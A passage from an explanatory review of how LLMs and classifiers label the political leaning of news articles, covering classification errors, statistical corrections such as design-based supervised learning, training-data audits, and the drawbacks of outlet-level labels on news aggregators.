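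The evidence on leaning is weaker. Hernandes and Corsi found that GPT-4 rated outlets further left than Media Bias/Fact Check, but by an average of only 0.08 steps on the seven-point scale. This difference would rarely change a label, and it could equally come from Media Bias/Fact Check placing outlets slightly too far right. Haider and colleagues say they can't rule out that GPT-4o and their human raters share a bias, which high correlations wouldn't reveal.

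### Different prompts, different models

Small changes to a prompt can affect the answer. When Haroon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its accuracy on YouTube videos fell from 64% to 62%, which could be chance. Khan and colleagues found larger effects from using different names for the same outlet. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave the service's name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its X handle. Some models also responded differently when the prompt gave an outlet's age in years instead of the year it was founded.

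Haider and colleagues ran an identical prompt five times on 50 articles, and GPT-4o gave the same leaning score every time for 35 of them. The average correlation between runs was 0.99. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but a reworded prompt or a new version of the model could still change the scores.

The choice of model can even reverse a study's conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeated an earlier analysis of whether Russian news credits officials for good economic news more often than it blames them for bad. Eight models labelled the same news fragments, and the labels from two of them, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, led to the opposite of the original finding. The models had to identify who the news held responsible, which should be more clear-cut than political leaning.

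Training after pre-training also affects a model's preferences among outlets. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built on the same version of Llama 3.1. A company that updates a model under the same name could therefore change the model's labels even if the news stays the same. Haider and colleagues warn that OpenAI could withdraw the models they use, and that switching to newer ones might mean labeling old articles again.

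Most of these results concern GPT-4o or older models. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to score leaning on a five-point scale and found it 80% accurate on 25 articles and three summaries of each. The usual margin of error for 100 independent texts would be about eight points, but these texts weren't independent because the summaries were based on the articles. The texts and classes also differ from those in the other tests, so the result can't show whether GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-4o. Newer models probably understand articles better, but if they also know more about outlets, they will need the same checks.

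### Correct according to whom?

A low score against AllSides labels may say more about the labels than about the model. Chatterjee compared models with these labels in June 2026:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, from instructions | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, from instructions | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini, after training on labelled articles | 72 |

Training raised GPT-4o mini's score by 22 points. It may have learned to judge articles better, or to recognise outlets, as BERT could.

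Chatterjee also found that how positively an article treated a partisan topic affected the untrained models' labels two to three times as strongly as the human labels. Chatterjee describes this as the models inflating the effect. But if the human labels mostly follow the outlet, they can't fully reflect what each article says. A model that judged each article correctly would then also appear to exaggerate, and training it on outlet labels would appear to fix the problem. Chatterjee's trained model did move closer to the human labels.

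*The explanation makes sense* treats the outlet-level ratings more cautiously, describing them as "reference conventions rather than objective ground truth". The study gave GPT models only the content of each article, to keep them from relying on the outlet.

Agreement with the ratings can also be circular. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) had ChatGPT score the opening paragraphs of articles from AllSides and found that the scores were generally consistent with the outlets' ratings. The paper calls the two measures independent, but ChatGPT could have learned from the ratings and roundups that AllSides has published online since 2012. Testing a model on articles published after its training data ends would be safer, provided the people who label them don't know the outlet either.

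## What happens when the labels are used in research and products?

Errors in individual labels don't necessarily cancel out in the total. Suppose a feed has 1,000 articles, of which 200 (20%) lean right, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of the right-leaning articles and 80% of the rest. It catches 160 of the 200 right-leaning articles and wrongly flags 160 of the other 800, so it labels 320 articles, or 32% of the feed, as right-leaning. The wrongly flagged articles outnumber the 40 it misses because the second group is four times as large.

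A researcher who knows the two rates can undo this. If *p* is the true share, *s* the share of right-leaning articles that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other articles that it wrongly flags, then the reported share is *r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.32 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.20$$

The correction fails if *s* and *f* were measured on a different kind of feed. On unfamiliar outlets, where classifiers usually do worse, *s* might fall to 60% and *f* rise to 30%. The classifier would then flag 120 + 240 = 360 articles, or 36%. With the old rates, the correction gives (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60, or about 27%, which is still a third higher than the true share of 20%.

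Small mistakes in the rates also affect the estimate. If the measured value of *f* had been 22% instead of 20%, the estimate for the first feed would have been 17%. The division magnifies such mistakes more when *s* and *f* are closer together.

Classification errors can also distort comparisons between feeds. With the original error rates, a feed with 40% right-leaning articles would be reported as 44%, so its lead over the first feed would shrink from 20 points to 12. If the error rates differ between feeds, the results can show a difference that doesn't exist. Two feeds that both have 20% right-leaning articles would be reported as 32% and 36% if one had familiar outlets and the other unfamiliar ones.

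### Counting political documents in AI training data

The audit by Ceron and colleagues depends on this kind of count. In the collections used for pre-training, they found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In two collections for post-training, the later stage when a model learns to respond to users, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3. The first version of the audit, from 2025, used a different classifier on older collections, and its ratios ranged from about 3 to 12. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both versions, but the size of the imbalance is much less certain.

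In the test on hand-labelled news articles, the current classifier missed 41% of left-leaning articles and 25% of right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the audit may therefore undercount left-leaning documents. If these misses were the classifier's only errors, a reported ratio of 2 left-leaning documents to 1 right-leaning document would correspond to a true ratio of about 2.5 (2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.59).

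Wrongly flagged documents are a bigger source of uncertainty. The classifier combines two language models and flags a document unless both label it neutral. One of the models wrongly flagged 10% of the neutral news articles in the test, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged at least that many. But it flagged only 5.4% of all documents in the pre-training collections on average, so its false-flag rate must be much lower there. This is probably because much of the neutral text is programming code, arithmetic or casual conversation, which is easier to recognise as non-political than a balanced news report.

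That is reassuring, but it also means the news test can't provide the rate needed for a correction. The classifier labels about 95% of the documents neutral, so if it wrongly flagged just 1% of neutral documents, those errors would make up almost a fifth of all flagged documents. The researchers also tested the classifier on documents from the training data itself, but left out neutral ones. Hand-labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged documents would provide that rate.

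Because of the unequal error rates, a developer trying to balance a collection could also make it less balanced. Suppose it contained 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning documents. The classifier would find about 590 of the left-leaning documents and 750 of the right-leaning ones. If the developer deleted 160 right-leaning documents to equalise these counts, the collection would actually contain 1,000 left-leaning documents and 840 right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues argue for documenting what the data contains and do not recommend such balancing.

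As a second check, they counted documents by outlet. Ignoring neutral articles, they called an outlet left-leaning if more of its hand-labelled articles leaned left than right, and right-leaning otherwise. This gave 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets. In the three collections with web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents from these outlets came from the left-leaning ones.

This support is weaker than it seems. The left-leaning group's share would have been 79% even if all 94 outlets had supplied the same number of documents. An outlet with 30 neutral articles, six left-leaning ones and five right-leaning ones would count as left-leaning, and so would everything it published. The paper calls the check "classifier-free" but also says that it covers only documents the classifier had marked as left or right, in which case the two estimates are not independent.

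The audit also compared the positions in the training data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, using separate stance labels that don't depend on the left and right counts. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of models and collections. However, the pre-training collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would resemble almost any of them. The result is consistent with models picking up positions from their training data, but it is not enough to establish that a particular collection caused a model's answers.

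### Errors that look like findings

Researchers often want to explain the labels as well as count them, for example by asking whether newspapers owned by a large chain print more right-leaning articles than independent newspapers do. Suppose the true share is 20% in both groups, but the classifier learned from the chain's papers and is less accurate on the independent ones. With the rates from the two feeds, it would label 32% of the chain's articles and 36% of the independents' as right-leaning. With 10,000 articles in each group, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.7 points, so this false 4-point difference would be highly significant in an ordinary statistical test.

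Statisticians call errors systematic when they are related to another variable in the analysis. If a classifier is more accurate on some outlets than on others, its errors will be systematic in any study where the explanatory variable is tied to the outlet, such as ownership, region or readership.

In a simple regression with one explanatory variable, random misclassification only weakens a real relationship, as TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. Many researchers assume that misclassification always has this effect. But with several variables, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can bias the estimate in any direction.

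One study shows how classifier errors can distort research findings, using 448,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, was 92% accurate on them, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes seemed slightly less likely to be toxic, but with the human labels there was no detectable relationship. Another regression detected a relationship when it used the human labels but not when it used Perspective's. Most political leaning classifiers are far less accurate than 92%.

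TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported scores such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

Large language models have the same problem, complicated by the many models and prompts researchers can choose from. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and human ones. They measured the risk of a wrong conclusion as the average of two rates: how often a model's labels produced a significant effect where the human labels showed none, and how often they missed or reversed an effect that the human labels showed. The average was 31% for the best models.

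For ideology and framing tasks, the risk of a wrong conclusion exceeded 65% with some models. Drawing conclusions at random, with "no effect" half the time, would give a risk of 62.5%, so these set-ups were no better than guessing. The articles in the news ideology task come from a collection of 37,554, exactly the size of the enlarged version of Baly and colleagues' dataset, in which the labels mostly follow the outlet. If it is the same collection, using labels from a model that judged every article correctly would sometimes lead to a conclusion counted as wrong.

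Researchers can also easily get a result they want through their choice of model and prompt. By choosing among the models and a few prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only one could produce a false positive by accident. Fixing the model and prompt before looking at the results would prevent this kind of selection, though the chosen model could still be wrong.

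### Correcting the estimates with a hand-labelled sample

A random sample of hand-labelled articles can correct the estimate without anyone knowing the classifier's error rates in advance. One method is design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It replaces each article's automatic label with

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

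Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted label and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the hand label. *R<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the article is in the hand-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the researcher selected the article for that sample. For articles outside the sample, the second term is zero, so the predicted label is unchanged.

Take the feed of unfamiliar outlets, where the classifier flags 360 of 1,000 articles although only 200 lean right. The researcher picks 100 articles at random and reads them, so *π<sub>i</sub>* is 0.1 and each correction counts ten times. On average, the sample would contain 8 right-leaning articles that the classifier missed and 24 others that it wrongly flagged. The corrected total is

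$$360 + 10 \times 8 - 10 \times 24 = 200$$

This is the true number, but in a real sample the corrected share would typically be off by about five percentage points because of chance. An estimate from the 100 hand labels alone would be off by only about four. To avoid adding this noise, Egami and colleagues use a second model's prediction as *g<sub>i</sub>* instead of the classifier's raw answer. They train this model to predict the hand labels from the classifier's output and other information, leaving out the hand label of the article it is predicting. In the example, this would bring the error just below four points. With a classifier that caught 95% of right-leaning articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, the error would fall to about two.

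In a published test on a news task with three classes, the older language model Flan-UL2 was right 40% of the time, and estimates of each class's share based on its labels alone were off by 10.6 percentage points on average. Design-based supervised learning with 100 hand labels removed nearly all of this bias. Its typical error was 4.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the hand labels alone. A poor classifier therefore adds little error once its labels are corrected, but it also saves little hand labeling.

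The method requires the researcher to sample articles so that each has a known chance of selection greater than zero, but the chances can differ. The researcher could read a random 20% of the articles from unfamiliar outlets and 5% of the rest, as long as the formula uses those probabilities. The guarantee would not hold if the researcher read only articles that are easy to judge, or only those from familiar outlets.

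The hand labels must also measure the political leaning of each article. If a researcher used AllSides' outlet ratings in place of *y<sub>i</sub>*, the method would accurately estimate how many articles came from right-rated outlets, but not how many articles leaned right. Egami and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the hand labels, and readers often disagree about political leaning.

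TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a different correction, which fits a model of the classifier's errors together with the regression. Unlike the 2023 version of design-based supervised learning, it also works when leaning is the explanatory variable instead of the outcome, as in a study of whether slanted articles get more clicks. In one simulation with systematic errors, uncorrected labels from a 74% accurate classifier gave an effect with the wrong sign, and this method recovered the true effect. The researcher has to specify correctly what the errors depend on. If a classifier does worse on unfamiliar outlets and the error model leaves this out, the corrected result can still be biased.

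Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and automatic labels without correction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend starting with hand labels and using a classifier only if those labels don't settle the question. The same hand labels can then be used to correct for the classifier's errors.

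### News diets measured by article and by outlet

Studies of what people read online have often assigned each article its outlet's slant instead of classifying articles individually. *Partisan Sharing* (2014), a study of Facebook users, lists this assumption among its limitations but calls it reasonable, because even factual articles often follow their outlet's slant. Braghieri and colleagues tested how much the assumption affects results.

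The researchers scored slant with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google that they had trained on 3,033 articles rated by experts. Neither the experts nor the model had the outlet's name. On 726 other articles, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the experts' ratings was 0.71, up from 0.50 before this training. The researchers combined the scores with Facebook's counts of who clicked on each article in 2019.

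Facebook's data groups users by the political pages they like, not by party. The researchers therefore used Twitter data to estimate how many users in each group were registered Democrats or Republicans. If *S<sub>R</sub>* and *S<sub>D</sub>* are the average slants of the articles that registered Republicans and Democrats clicked on, their polarisation index is

$$P = \frac{S_R - S_D}{5}$$

The scale runs from −2.5 to +2.5, so the index is 1 if Republicans read only the most right-wing articles and Democrats only the most left-wing ones, and 0 if both groups' articles have the same average slant. The index was 0.16, but it fell to 0.10 when the researchers replaced every article's score with its outlet's average.

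The article-level gap was 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article, while the outlet-level gap would be about 58%. Both figures use the same scores, so they differ because of which articles people read within each outlet, not because two organisations rated the outlets differently. At the *New York Post*, for example, the average article that conservative users clicked on was 0.69 points to the right of the average for liberal users. Outlet labels would give both sets of articles the same score.

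The version for a 2025 conference reported a much larger gap, 1.5 times the distance between the *Times* and Fox News. There, Braghieri and colleagues compared users whom Facebook's data classed as liberal or conservative, and these groups probably contain more strong partisans than the parties' registered members do. Estimates of how polarised news reading is therefore depend heavily on which people are compared. Using article-level scores, however, raised the estimate by about half in both versions.

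A separate record of people's web browsing, which included their party registration, gave an index within 3% of the Facebook estimate. It also allowed the researchers to compare ways of reaching the news:

| How the reader arrived | Gap between Republicans and Democrats | Gap within the same outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Outlet's homepage | 0.50 | 0.01 |

These gaps are in points on the five-point scale. Democrats and Republicans who went to an outlet's homepage chose different outlets but read articles of similar slant once there, so outlet averages would describe their reading differences well. On social media, outlet averages would miss part of the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker because the 0.12 gap is significant only at the 10% level.

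Topics don't explain the result either. When the researchers gave each article the average slant of its topic, the index dropped to 0.01. Democrats and Republicans mostly read about the same topics, but in differently slanted articles.

Studies of who shares an article have similar findings. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) found that the average political leaning of an outlet's audience can misrepresent which party's supporters a particular story appeals to, especially when the outlet is moderate. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) cites American research that found considerably more political separation in news sharing when it measured individual stories instead of outlets. Like other audience-based measures, sharing patterns do not measure a story's slant itself.

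### Labels on news aggregators

An aggregator such as AllSides shows articles about an event from several outlets, normally with each outlet's rating beside its article. A reader who sees "Left" beside one article and "Right" beside another may reasonably think the labels describe the articles rather than the outlets.

At least half of the articles from *The New York Times*, and at least half of those from Fox News, don't lean the way their outlet does. If someone picked one article at random from each, the chance that both leaned the way their outlet does would therefore be at most one in four. The chance could be higher for articles on the same controversial event, because controversial subjects attract more slanted coverage.

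Braghieri and colleagues note that outlets with different slants publish identical news agency articles. An aggregator that labels articles by outlet could therefore show the same text twice, once as left and once as right, to a reader trying to compare perspectives.

Labels based on outlets can also make a selection of articles seem more varied than it is. AllSides balances its news feed by outlet rating, but the feed's articles on a court ruling that day could still all be neutral reports. Braghieri and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing public policy, that adding outlets does not necessarily bring a proportional increase in the variety of articles people read.

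Social media changes which of an outlet's articles people see. Strongly slanted articles were about four times as likely as centrist ones to be shared publicly at least 100 times on Facebook. A Facebook feed therefore probably contains fewer of the neutral articles that an outlet label misdescribes, but it may contain more strongly slanted ones that contradict the label. An error rate for everything an outlet publishes won't necessarily apply to a feed.

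Studies have documented mislabelled articles and understated polarisation. Harm to readers is plausible, but these studies measured articles, clicks and shares, not how people respond to a label. A conservative might skip a balanced report on a tax bill because an aggregator marks it "Left", or a reader might trust a one-sided article because it is marked "Center". But seeing the outlet's name made little difference to how Budak and colleagues' judges rated articles, so a label might affect what people open more than how they judge what they read.

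Outlets and journalists could be harmed too. If a newspaper is labeled for its opinion section, a reporter whose articles are all even-handed would get the same label, and could lose readers or income if readers or advertisers avoided it. Small outlets would be more exposed than large ones, because raters have fewer of their articles to judge and may take longer to correct a mistake. An outlet label can also protect a newspaper by letting a very one-sided article pass as "Center".

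An aggregator could test whether outlet labels mislead readers by showing the same articles to different readers, randomly assigned to see the outlet's label, an article-level label or no label. It could compare which articles each group opened to see whether the outlet's label drives people away from balanced reporting. It could also ask readers afterwards where each article stood politically, to see whether they took the outlet's label as a description of the text.
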